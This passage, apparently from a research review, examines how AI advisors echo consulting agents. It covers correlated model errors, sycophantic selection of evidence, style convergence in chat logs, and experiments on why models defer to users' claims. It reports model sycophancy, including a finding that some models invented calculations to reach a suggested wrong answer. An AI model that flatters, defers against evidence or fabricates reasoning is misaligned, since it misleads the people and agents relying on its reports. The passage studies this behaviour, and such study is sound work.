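To catch an error, the advisor must both refrain from echoing and have the right blind answer, which gives the second formula. The other two apply Bayes' rule. Here are the results for an agent that is right 70% of the time and an advisor whose blind answers are right 80% of the time:

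| Echo rate (e) | Advisor's accuracy | Share of agent's errors caught | Agent right, given agreement | Agent right, given disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 0.775 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | 0.725 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | No disagreements |

An advisor that echoes half the time loses only five points of accuracy, because the agent it copies is usually right. But it catches half as many errors as an independent advisor would. Out of 100 questions, the agent gets 30 wrong. An independent advisor objects to 24 of those wrong answers and 14 of the 70 correct ones, while the echoing advisor objects to 12 wrong answers and 7 correct ones.

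How much the echoing matters depends on what the agent does with an objection. If the agent adopts the advisor's answer, it gets 80 of 100 answers right with the independent advisor and 75 with the echoing one. If it investigates every disagreement and always finds the truth, it gets 94 and 82. The loss is then 12 answers instead of 5, and a developer who tracked only the advisor's accuracy would miss most of it.

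The last column of the table doesn't change because echoing removes the same proportion of good and bad objections. When the advisor disagrees, the agent should take it just as seriously as before, but agreement is weaker evidence. It multiplies the odds that the agent is right by 4 when the advisor is independent, but only by 1.5 when the advisor echoes half the time. An agent that doesn't know about the echoing will be 90% confident when it should be 78% confident. If it asks two such advisors and both agree, it will be 97% confident when it should be 84% confident.

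Echoing can make an advisor look better. If the agent is right 90% of the time, an advisor that starts to echo half its answers improves from 80% accuracy to 85%, but the share of the agent's errors it catches falls from 80% to 40%. Giving way may be reasonable for the advisor. Kim and Ryu note in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that a person can't ignore the information in someone else's instruction, even when their own evidence contradicts it. An advisor optimized only for accuracy would copy a more accurate agent every time, and consulting it would be pointless. The agent already has its own view, so it gains most from hearing what the advisor would have said without seeing that view.

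The assumption that echoing is random is the weakest part of this model. An advisor that defers mainly when its blind answer is unreliable does less damage than the table suggests, and its remaining objections deserve more weight than they would under random echoing. An advisor that defers to a confident tone does more damage if agents sound more confident when they are wrong. Measured rates of harmful and helpful flips can replace the single number e.

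### When the two models share errors

The table also assumes that the agent and the advisor make unrelated mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

(1 − p)(1 − q) + ρ · √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)),

which has the same form as the formula for false agreement that Gorbett and colleagues use. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.8, both are wrong on 6% of questions if ρ is zero. Any positive correlation raises that figure, even if the advisor never sees the agent's view.

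Choosing a realistic value for ρ takes some care because researchers measure shared error in different ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with one third if the models had picked wrong options at random. Across 349 models on a second leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same option in 99.9% of their shared errors, although the companies had announced no connection between the two models.

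These percentages can't be used as values of ρ. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers are always the same, so the percentage would be 100% for every pair. They do show how shared habits make agreement weaker evidence when there are more options. With four options and the same p and q, an agent whose advisor agrees with it is right 97% of the time if wrong answers are chosen at random, and 94% of the time if the two give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong.

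*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) offers a closer match. It tested nine models from seven families. In one task, the models chose which of two hypotheses better explained a situation, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.33. Putting that correlation into the formula raises the rate at which the agent and advisor are both wrong from 6% to 12%. The agent is then right 84% of the time when the two agree, and the advisor catches 60% of the agent's errors.

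Those figures are almost the same as for an independent advisor that echoes a quarter of the time, but hiding the agent's view would stop only the echoing. An advisor with both problems does worse than one with either alone. With ρ at 0.33 and e at 0.5, the agent's answer is right 76% of the time when the advisor agrees, and the advisor catches only 30% of errors.

In other recent measurements, Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between models' text verdicts on false claims. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models current in mid-2026 and found correlations of 0.46 on a broad mix of questions and 0.38 on a harder set. In the example, the advisor would catch 65% of the agent's errors at a correlation of 0.25 and 52% at 0.46. These percentages are only illustrative, since correlations vary with the task and the pair of models.

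Shared errors can make a model too lenient when it reviews another model's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used strong models to grade the answers of others and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. The paper also describes a parallel study by Goel and colleagues (2025), who used a similarity measure that accounts for accuracy and found that judges favour models similar to themselves and that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A strong advisor from the same company as a cheaper executor may therefore be too lenient with its work even without accommodation.

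Consulting more advisors helps less than one might expect. If k advisors have an average error correlation of φ, the number of independent advisors they are worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

In Kohli's main task, the nine models' errors had an average correlation (φ) of 0.39, so together they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. People often disagree on these questions, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

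Chen avoids that difficulty by using questions with definite answers. In a larger pool of 67 models, every model failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that pairwise figures can understate how often a whole panel fails together.

Asking one model the same question many times does not replace consulting a panel. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) examined 265,000 answers, with 50 samples for each case, and found that a model's agreement with itself indicates correctness only under some conditions. The errors that models made most consistently also recurred across providers more often than expected from the models' individual error rates.

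### Evidence chosen to fit a hypothesis

An advisor can mislead an agent by choosing which true facts to pass on, even if it never endorses the agent's conclusion. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* models the effect on someone who reasons perfectly. The person sees initial data, d₀, and assigns each hypothesis h a probability, p(h | d₀). They then pick one hypothesis, h\*, with probability p(h\* | d₀), tell it to a chatbot, and ask for more evidence.

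An unbiased chatbot ignores h\* and returns examples from the real process. As these accumulate, the person comes to favour whichever hypothesis fits reality best. A sycophantic chatbot returns examples drawn from p(d | h\*), the data one would expect to see if h\* were true. The person doesn't know this and updates as usual. Averaged over the hypotheses the person might have stated and the examples that might have come back, the result is

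E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀),

where d₁ is the new example. On average, the person's beliefs end up where they started, because the chatbot has only fed their own expectations back to them.

Individual agents' beliefs do change, however. Suppose a coding agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the cache is causing its crashes and a 30% chance that the database is. If the cache were at fault, 80% of log excerpts would point to it; if the database were, 40% would still point to the cache. The advisor picks excerpts in the proportions expected if whichever theory the agent mentions were true. If the agent mentions the cache, one excerpt raises its confidence in the cache to 75% on average. If it mentions the database, one excerpt raises its confidence in the database to 41% on average. The real cause of the crashes affects neither figure. After enough excerpts, 70% of such agents would be certain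 of the cache and 30% certain of the database, in line with their initial guesses.

*A Rational Analysis* tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind the sequence, which was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds, they stated a hypothesis, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and received a new sequence from a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Most people's first ideas, such as "even numbers going up by two", are narrower than the true rule, so an example that fits them, like 8, 10, 12, can never show that they are wrong.

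The experiment had five conditions. Depending on the condition, the chatbot gave sequences that fitted the participant's hypothesis, gave sequences that contradicted it, took sequences from a fixed random list, followed an instruction to be agreeable, or ran the game without special instructions about which sequences to choose. Every sequence in the first three conditions obeyed the true rule.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
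|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that contradict the hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable, with no rule for choosing sequences | 11.8% | Not given here |
| Sequences that fit the hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Participants with the default chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. Participants who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those with the default chatbot (p < 0.001), and most of those who didn't find it stopped trusting their first idea. The evidence is stronger for the effect on confidence than for the effect on discovery. Confirming and contradicting sequences produced very different changes in confidence, but their discovery rates, 8.4% and 14.1%, were not significantly different.

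Dropout may have affected the comparison. In the random condition, 16% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming condition. The puzzle is also abstract and has no stakes, and its rule suits the theory well because confirming examples are so uninformative. If the agent's hypothesis were too broad instead of too narrow, examples that fit it could still reveal the error.

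The participants were people, but the proof requires only a recipient that treats selected examples as a fair sample. An AI agent could easily do that when it reads log excerpts chosen by an advisor. The echo model does not cover this problem, because the advisor need not state a verdict. Asking for counterexamples may not be the best alternative. In the experiment, participants discovered the rule more often when they saw random sequences than when they saw sequences that contradicted their guess, perhaps because a sequence such as 2, 8, 14 rules out "going up by two" but still suggests a rule about equal steps. For the crashing web service, a random sample of log entries from the minutes before each crash might be more useful than entries the advisor selected as evidence for or against the cache.

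## Style convergence in recorded conversations

The echo rates in the formal models are assumptions. Researchers have used recorded conversations to measure how much language models adapt to whoever is writing to them, although nearly all of this work concerns style.

### The coordination measure

Several of these studies count how often a reply repeats a feature of the message before it, such as a noun or a class of function words. The usual measure, coordination, is the rate at which replies contain the feature when the message before them does, minus the rate across all replies. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues applied it to lawyers and Wikipedia editors.

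Suppose coding agents send an advisor 200 messages, 40 of which contain the word "cache". The advisor uses the word in 36 of its 40 replies to those messages and in 4 of its other 160 replies. Its rate of use is 36/40, or 0.90, in replies to messages containing "cache" and 40/200, or 0.20, across all replies. The advisor's coordination on "cache" is the difference, 0.70, which is very high.

Yet all 36 of those replies could have been denials that the cache was at fault. An advisor can hardly answer a question about the cache without using the word "cache", so a high score on a noun may reflect only the topic. Function words are less affected because people need them whatever the topic.

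In seminar slides on the measure, Noble (2018) lists two other weaknesses: scores for different features aren't comparable, and they depend on how long the messages are. A little algebra shows why. Let f be the share of prompts that contain the feature, and let p₁ and p₀ be the rates at which replies contain it after prompts with and without it. Then

coordination = (1 − f)(p₁ − p₀).

Long messages contain almost every class of function word, which pushes f toward 1 and the score toward 0, however strongly the other party reacts. Suppose that a negation in a message makes a negation in the reply 20 percentage points more likely, whoever is replying. If 40% of the agent's messages contain a negation, the advisor scores 0.12. If the advisor writes longer messages and 80% of them contain a negation, the agent scores 0.04. The advisor looks three times as accommodating as the agent, even though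 both react equally.

Message length may also have distorted some of the research on power. *Not that much power* (2018) found in two datasets that the effect of social power on linguistic alignment vanished or reversed after controlling for simple features such as utterance length. This is a reason to be cautious about the finding that lawyers echo Justices and about predicting that an advisor will echo an orchestrator more than it echoes a subagent.

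### ChatGPT and its users

In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) applied the measure from *Chameleons in imagined conversations* (2011) to WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. The sample had up to 5,000 conversations of 2 to 10 exchanges in each of eight languages.

Blevins scored nine classes of function words, such as articles and pronouns, and the 100 most frequent nouns in each language. Where possible, the list included only nouns with a synonym, so that using a listed noun was a choice. For a human comparison, Blevins used DailyDialog, a collection of everyday English conversations, and a set of English technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system.

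| Who is replying (English) | Function words, average | Negations only | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, to a user | 0.068 | 0.213 | 0.442 |
| User, to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.081 | 0.141 |
| Person, in DailyDialog | 0.036 | −0.005 | 0.132 |
| Person asking for help, in Ubuntu chats | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.104 |
| Person giving help, in Ubuntu chats | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.103 |

People adapted to ChatGPT about as much as they adapt to each other. ChatGPT's adaptation score was about twice its users' on function words and three times theirs on nouns, and it was higher on both in all eight languages. Its average function-word score ranged from 0.048 in Portuguese to 0.135 in Italian, but the Italian dictionary covered only five of the nine function-word classes, and one of those five, quantifiers, scored 0.337.

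Negations account for a good part of the English gap. Without them, the averages fall to 0.050 for ChatGPT and 0.029 for users. Negations also depend on content more than most function words do. If a user writes that a program doesn't run, an explanation of why it doesn't run will also contain a negation.

The noun scores are harder to interpret. In the Ubuntu chats, the people giving help scored no higher on nouns than the people they were helping, so having to take up the topic of a question may not explain why ChatGPT scored higher than its users. Length may matter more, because a long answer has more room to repeat the user's nouns, and the English WildChat sample has over ten times as much text as the Ubuntu sample for the same number of conversations and the same average number of turns. ChatGPT probably does adapt more than people do, but the factor of three is not a reliable measure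 of how much more.

The sample covers only GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are several generations old, and both come from one company. Newer advisors may behave differently.

### Change over a conversation

Blevins also tested whether coordination rises or falls as a conversation goes on. Of 32 trends, one for each combination of language, speaker and type of word, 10 were statistically significant, with four rising and six falling. In Russian, for example, both users and ChatGPT coordinated more on function words over time, while in Portuguese both coordinated less. Chance would produce one or two significant trends out of 32, so some of these are probably real.

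Other researchers did find a pattern. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (2026) analysed 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, a later model that also appears in WildChat. The model adapted strongly in its first reply and then levelled off, while users gradually converged in their use of pronouns such as "I" and "you". *Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry* reports that users from different countries and the models they chatted with casually grew more alike over time.

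These results can be consistent with a flat trend in coordination. Coordination measures how much a speaker reacts to the latest message, whereas *Who Accommodates Whom?* compares the similarity between partners with the similarity between strangers. As Blevins points out, a steady reaction at every turn can add up to growing similarity.

The finding about the first reply is the most relevant to advisors, because a consultation is often a single message and a single answer. If models do most of their adapting in that first reply, keeping consultations short won't prevent it.

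Two parties can also grow less alike while one of them keeps echoing the other. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles* tracked 148,484 human-AI conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong. It reports that the parties converged semantically about 77% of the time and diverged linguistically about 57% of the time, and that the AI adapted more than the people did. These frequencies aren't directly comparable to a coordination score, which is a difference between two probabilities.

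Suppose a model's answers get longer during a conversation, so that the share containing a quantifier rises from 40% to 70%, while the share of the user's messages containing one stays at 40%. The two styles have diverged, but each of the model's replies may still be a few percentage points more likely to contain a quantifier if the user has just used one.

Semantic convergence doesn't prove agreement either. Two parties arguing about the same thing make statements that are close in meaning, and in the study, convergence depended partly on how tightly a conversation kept to its topic.

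The choice of measure can reverse a result within one dataset. In *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the complexity of people's and models' sentences by length, depth of grammatical structure and distance between related words. They divided each conversation into eight phases and checked whether the gap in complexity between the speakers shrank.

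In 7,850 English conversations between people and models, the gap between the two speakers' combined complexity scores shrank in 41% of cases. It shrank in 47% when the turns were shuffled at random, so these scores showed no sign of convergence. The speakers did move closer in their overall pattern across four complexity measures. But that comparison could match a person's longer sentences with a model's more deeply nested ones, so a reader might not notice any resemblance.

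### Where the convergence comes from

If style convergence came from training models to please people, it should be stronger in models with that training. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2026), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, compared eight models trained only to predict text against eight versions further trained to follow instructions. The models came from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families and had 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

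Each model read at least the first five turns of a conversation between two people and then took over for one of them. The 2,707 conversations came from DailyDialog, film scripts and radio interviews. This made it possible to compare the model's reply with the original speaker's reply at the same point and with a random utterance from the same collection.

In 44 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, the model's use of function words was closer to the previous turn than that of a random utterance. The models also reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words than people did in 79% of the combinations. But the instruction-tuned models generally converged less than the versions without that training. The exception was proper nouns, which the instruction-tuned models repeated more than people did. Larger models also converged slightly less on most measures, but this difference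 was not significant.

The paper tentatively attributes the convergence to learning to predict text. Many training documents have a single author and a consistent style, so a model that learns to continue them also learns to match their style. If so, an advisor's tendencies to copy wording and to agree may have separate causes, and a developer who reduces one may leave the other in place. However, the evidence for this comes from only two model families, and instruction tuning changes much more than a model's eagerness to please.

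The details also differed from human behaviour. Models trained only on text prediction seemed to converge more than people on quantifiers, for instance. But the largest Llama model used few quantifiers whether or not the previous speaker had used one, and most turns contain none, so its replies usually matched. Some instruction-tuned Gemma models matched less because they used too many conjunctions. The similarity score in this experiment can't distinguish such habits from adaptation, whereas the coordination measure subtracts the speaker's usual rate.

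On most measures, the models' first replies resembled the earlier turns of the speaker they had replaced more than those of the other speaker, as human replies did, so the models did not just copy the latest message. An advisor that has already written something may likewise keep to its own style.

### Models talking to models

The closest match to one agent consulting another is a conversation between two models. According to Blevins and colleagues, Kandra and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o in such conversations and found that the agents adapted to each other's syntax. Their sentence structures grew more alike as the conversations went on, so a model can converge without a human partner.

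It is less clear that the agents were responding to each other as partners. Both read the same growing transcript, and two models that continue the same text may become more alike for that reason alone. The agents were also only conversing, and neither had to judge the other's work.

Two copies of a model may also sound alike without adapting to each other. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents play a game in which one describes an abstract shape and the other has to find it among 20 pieces. They compared these pairs with 42 pairs of people who had played a similar game. To find out how much overlap the task itself produces, they also created artificial pairs of players who had never talked to each other, by combining rounds about the same shape from two different pairs.

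Among people, about one turn in five contained wording shared with the partner, while artificial pairs of people shared almost none. Among GPT-5 agents, an average of 97.9% of turns contained shared wording in real pairs and 98.2% in artificial ones. The agents would have used the same words with anybody, partly because their turns were about eight times as long as people's. An advisor that runs on the same model as the consulting agent may therefore share much of its vocabulary before reading any of the handoff.

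The agents also didn't get the main practical benefit of convergence, which is shorter messages. By late in the game, people had settled on short labels and used only about 30% as many content words as at the start, while the agents still used about 90%. However, nothing in the game rewarded short messages, and the agents' sessions were shorter, with each shape coming up 1.72 times on average compared with 3.93 for people.

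Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, recorded both style and opinion. They assigned pairs of models to opposite sides of 20 controversial topics and had them debate for 20 turns. Each model debated a copy of itself and then other models. Ko and Geiping converted every reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that places similar texts close together. If s_A and s_B are the embeddings of the final replies that models A and B give when debating their own copies, and m is A's final reply when debating B, then A's movement toward B is

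α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|².

A value of 0 means that A did not move toward B's style, and 1 means that A matched it fully. The averages ranged from 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano, so some models are far easier to influence than others. Particular habits also spread: Claude Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so more. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 made their partners more flattering.

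Across 17 pairings, the final replies of two different models were on average 24% closer when the models had debated each other than when each had debated a copy of itself. Part of this may be due to subject matter, because two replies from the same debate are more likely to be about the same point than replies from separate debates.

After each turn, the models also answered a questionnaire about their position on the topic. The Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift toward neutral whichever side they were assigned, and GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it. This looks like the models' views converging, but the models could also be returning to their own opinions. Models that debated without an assigned side settled on different positions, most of which were not neutral.

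Grok 4.1 kept a strongly supportive position throughout. Ko and Geiping note that its replies grew more like its opponents' while their positions stayed apart, much as lawyers before the Supreme Court echo the Justices they are trying to persuade. The convergence was slight, with final replies at most 12% closer in any of Grok's pairings.

None of these studies shows that matching a partner's words leads a model to adopt the partner's conclusions. To test that, a researcher would have to change how the consulting agent writes while keeping its opinion the same.

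## Experiments on whose claims move a model, and why

To find out why a model abandons a correct answer, researchers take a question that it answers correctly and add a sentence in favour of a wrong answer. They vary who says the sentence, how firmly the speaker says it, or who will read the model's reply. Most of this work bears on two explanations. According to the *approval account*, models agree with people because their training rewarded agreement. According to the *evidence-weighting account*, a model treats any claim in its context as evidence, whoever made it, and sometimes gives it too much weight.

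The difference matters when an AI advisor is answering another agent rather than a person. A model that agrees only to please someone who will judge its answer should do little to accommodate a coding agent that makes no such judgment. But if the model treats every claim as evidence, the agent's "I'm certain it's the cache" will sway it about as much as a developer's would.

Approval could also work in two ways. A model might adjust its answer to whoever will judge it, which would be a strategy, or it might have picked up a habit of agreeing during training and now agree with everyone. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) draws a similar line between human sycophancy, which is deliberate and pursues a goal, and AI sycophancy, which comes out of training data and the objectives that training optimizes. The possibilities lead to different predictions:

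| Explanation | The asker can't see the answer | The asker only wishes for an answer | The asker is an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval as a strategy | Less deference | Deference | Less deference |
| Approval as a habit | No change | Deference | No change, if the message reads like a user's |
| Evidence weighting | No change | No deference | Depends on how reliable the agent seems |

### Rewards for agreeing

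The best-known case for the approval account is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023). As Shapira and colleagues summarise it, people give higher ratings to answers that affirm the user, and so do the preference models that stand in for human raters during training. Training on those ratings therefore rewards agreement even when the user is wrong.

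Later experiments confirm that people like agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, people considered an invented personal conflict or one from their own lives. They rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than answers willing to fault them, and were more willing to use the sycophantic model again.

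Users seem to reward agreeableness only up to a point. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept challenging its answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying, but they did not rate two deliberately sycophantic versions any higher than the ordinary one. In Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 1,500 people made decisions with a chatbot's help and found an extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. Users' ratings may therefore discourage developers from making models less agreeable than they are now, without encouraging them to make models more agreeable.

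This evidence establishes an incentive, but showing that the incentive produced the behaviour requires changing the training. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher did this in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, a 2025 preprint later published in *Nature* (2026). They trained models to sound warmer, and the models became less accurate and more sycophantic. Training a model's social manner can therefore affect what it says about facts.

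Warmth and deference may still be partly separate. In one of the preprint's comparisons, a colder version of Llama-70B scored 85.4 and the original scored 78.3. When the prompt included a belief held by the user, the colder version's score fell 7.7 points to 77.7, and the original's fell 6.5 points to 71.8. The colder version gave better answers overall, but the user's belief lowered its score slightly more.

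### The same false claim from different sources

Shapira and colleagues make the main case for the evidence-weighting account. They tested four frontier models: Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI. For each model, they took multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly without a suggestion, then added one sentence in favour of a wrong option. To make the suggestion tempting, they chose the wrong option that another model found most plausible.

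The prompts attributed the same claim, that the answer was B, to different sources: the user, a friend the user had asked, a professor, a textbook, or several independent experts. All of these sources shifted the models' answers. An apparently credible source did so far more often than the user, and the user did so somewhat more than an unnamed third party. The difference between the user and the third party best fits the approval account, since the opinion of a friend with no credentials is worth about as much as the user's.

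Answers from a lookup tool had a particularly strong effect, and most models moved nearly as much when the user only reported that a tool had returned the answer. A coding agent that writes "the profiler points to the cache" may therefore sway an advisor almost as much as the profiler's own output would, even if the agent has misread that output.

In another test, an independent source came with a track record: it was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models followed it more often as the figure rose. Some of this movement is what a careful reasoner would do. Suppose a question has ten options, and the model gives its own answer a probability of 90% and the suggested one 5%, so that the odds are 18 to 1 against the suggestion. If the source spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong options, its word multiplies the odds in favour of the suggestion by

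p / ((1 − p) / 9),

where p is its accuracy. This comes to 2.25 for the 20% source, 9 for the 50% source and 81 for the 90% source. The odds against the suggestion fall to 8 to 1 and 2 to 1 with the weaker sources, so the model should keep its answer. With the 90% source they reverse to 9 to 2 in favour, and the model should switch, although the suggestion is false. A source that tends to make the same tempting mistakes as everybody else would deserve less weight than this.

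Shapira and colleagues also tested prompts in which the user and another source disagreed, for example with a professor supporting one wrong answer and the user another. They swapped the two answers between the speakers to cancel out any difference in plausibility. When the models changed their answer, they sided with the more trustworthy source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin, whereas a model that put the user's approval first would side with the user more often.

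Older models mostly show the same order. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Qwen 2.5, when answering without reasoning, gave up 38% of its correct answers if the user suggested a wrong one and 84% if a Stanford professor did. When it reasoned first, these figures fell to 8% and 21%. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave way to the user on 17% of questions when it reasoned and 8% when it didn't. Some models also invented calculations or left out counterarguments to reach the suggested answer. Shapira and colleagues asked only for an option's letter, so their rates may not carry over to an advisor that writes out an explanation.

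### Deferring less and learning less

A model that ignores the user's mistakes may simply ignore everyone. To check this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had got wrong and had the user or a credible source suggest the right answer. Half of the suggestions were now corrections. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 behaved very differently:

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion |
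|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Neither model separated good suggestions from bad ones well, though Opus 5 looks like a much better advisor than Sonnet 5 on the user's suggestions alone. Each rate is an average over good and bad suggestions. If the two kinds count equally, Opus 5 accepted at most 54% of the credible source's corrections, even if it rejected all of the source's mistakes, and Sonnet 5 adopted at least 96% of those mistakes. A consulting agent that has found a decisive log entry might therefore have trouble getting Opus 5 to accept it.

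Instructions against sycophancy had the same problem. They made the models follow both the user and reliable sources less, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models). This tradeoff may be avoidable. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, had six models consider what they would answer if the prompt had suggested the opposite. This brought sycophancy close to zero, and the models still responded to real evidence.

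Shapira and colleagues then looked for a shared cause inside two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each model, they collected 512 cases in which it had given way to the user and estimated how much each weight (one of the model's billions of parameters) contributed to this. They excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, then set the 1,000 strongest remaining contributors to zero.

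Llama then gave way to the user in 38% of cases instead of 57%, and Qwen in 29% instead of 51%. Zeroing random weights of similar size made almost no difference, and the models did about as well as before on most unrelated tasks. But they also became harder to correct. Measured in log-odds, Llama's movement toward a right answer from a reliable source fell by 53%, while its movement toward a user's wrong answer fell by only 35%. The balance was better in Qwen, where the same two measures fell by 25% and 42%. None of the 512 cases had involved a source other than the user, so the weights behind deference to users must also help models learn from other sources.

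The overlap is partial. When Shapira and colleagues selected weights again using only claims from reliable sources, 30% of the weights selected in Qwen and 39% in Llama matched the first set. Repeating the original selection with new examples reproduced 70% and 85%, while a selection based on recalling facts matched only about 1%. Some of the unmatched weights may therefore be specific to users' claims. Shared weights also don't rule out the approval account, because training on people's ratings could have strengthened a general readiness to accept claims.

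### Hiding the answer from the user

The most direct test of approval-seeking varies who will see the model's answer. Shapira and colleagues told the models in one condition that the user would see the answer and might reply, and in the other that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim appeared in both conditions and shifted the models' answers by a similar amount.

This result would mean little if the models had ignored the instructions about the audience, but two checks suggest that they had not. The models answered questions about who would receive the reply, and they also played a small game alongside the factual question. One option, "relay", earned points only if the user received the response, and the other, "safe", earned a fixed number either way, so a model had to take the audience into account to earn the most points.

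The result is good evidence that the models weren't seeking approval as a deliberate strategy, but it provides little evidence about whether they do so out of habit. A model that learned to agree during training could keep agreeing even when the user won't see its answer. The models were also told in both conditions that only factual correctness would count toward their score. Hiding the answer therefore removed the user's reaction, but the user's approval didn't count toward the score in either condition.

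Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, came closer to putting approval at stake. They tested 14 open models on about 42,600 factual questions. In one condition they added "I will be evaluating your response" to the user's opinion, and in another "I always trust AI expertise", which should discourage deference. Average accuracy differed by at most 2 percentage points between these conditions, so the models did not defer noticeably more to a user who was about to judge them.

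Other results are harder to explain by evidence alone. Shapira and colleagues also had users say things like "I really want the answer to be B". A wish is no reason to think that B is true, but Llama deferred to wishes about as often as to stated beliefs (58% and 57%), and Qwen did so more often (74% and 51%). A system prompt that warned Llama against being overly agreeable cut its deference to wishes to 4%, but its deference to beliefs fell only to 22%, and its deference to users who attached some kind of argument fell from 90% to 79%. This suggests that, at least in Llama, deferring to users' wishes is a separate problem from believing what they say.

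*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect in disputes where one party was the user. GPT-4.1 and Qwen 2.5 favoured the user, although being the user doesn't make someone right. Telling the models to ignore who the user was, or to estimate what they would say if they didn't know, left most of the bias in place. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic biased it against the user. An advisor asked to choose between the consulting agent's patch and someone else's might show the same bias, and removing the authors' names is likely to work better than telling it to ignore them.

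### What models learn at each stage of training

If ratings cause deference, it should be missing from *base models*, which have learned only to predict text. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of models from five lineages, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The versions included base models, models trained on example conversations, models then trained on preferences, and released products.

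They separated how hard a claim pushes a model from how firmly the model held its answer. If â is the model's own answer, x the suggested one and s the suggestion, then

- gap₀ = log p(â) − log p(x), without the suggestion
- gap(s) = log p(â | s) − log p(x | s), with it
- push = gap₀ − gap(s)

The model can switch to x only if the push is at least as large as gap₀. Suppose an advisor gives the database a probability of 60% and the cache 30%, which is a gap of 0.69. A push of 1 makes it prefer the cache. An advisor that starts with 95% and 2% has a gap of 3.9, so the same push leaves its answer unchanged. The second advisor looks more independent, even though the agent's claim influenced both equally.

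Later training widened the gaps by a factor of two to twenty but changed accuracy far less. Released models therefore switched less often than base models, even when the push was at least as strong. This could also partly explain why Opus 5 adopts so few suggestions, since we can't tell from the adoption rates whether it gives claims little weight or starts out very confident.

Base models already deferred to claims. A professor's claim moved them further than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time", and the order of influence changed little with further training. Yao and colleagues checked ten comparisons between speakers or wordings in each lineage and dataset, and the direction was the same in the base and released versions in 196 of 200 cases. This supports the evidence-weighting account, because nobody had rated the base models' answers.

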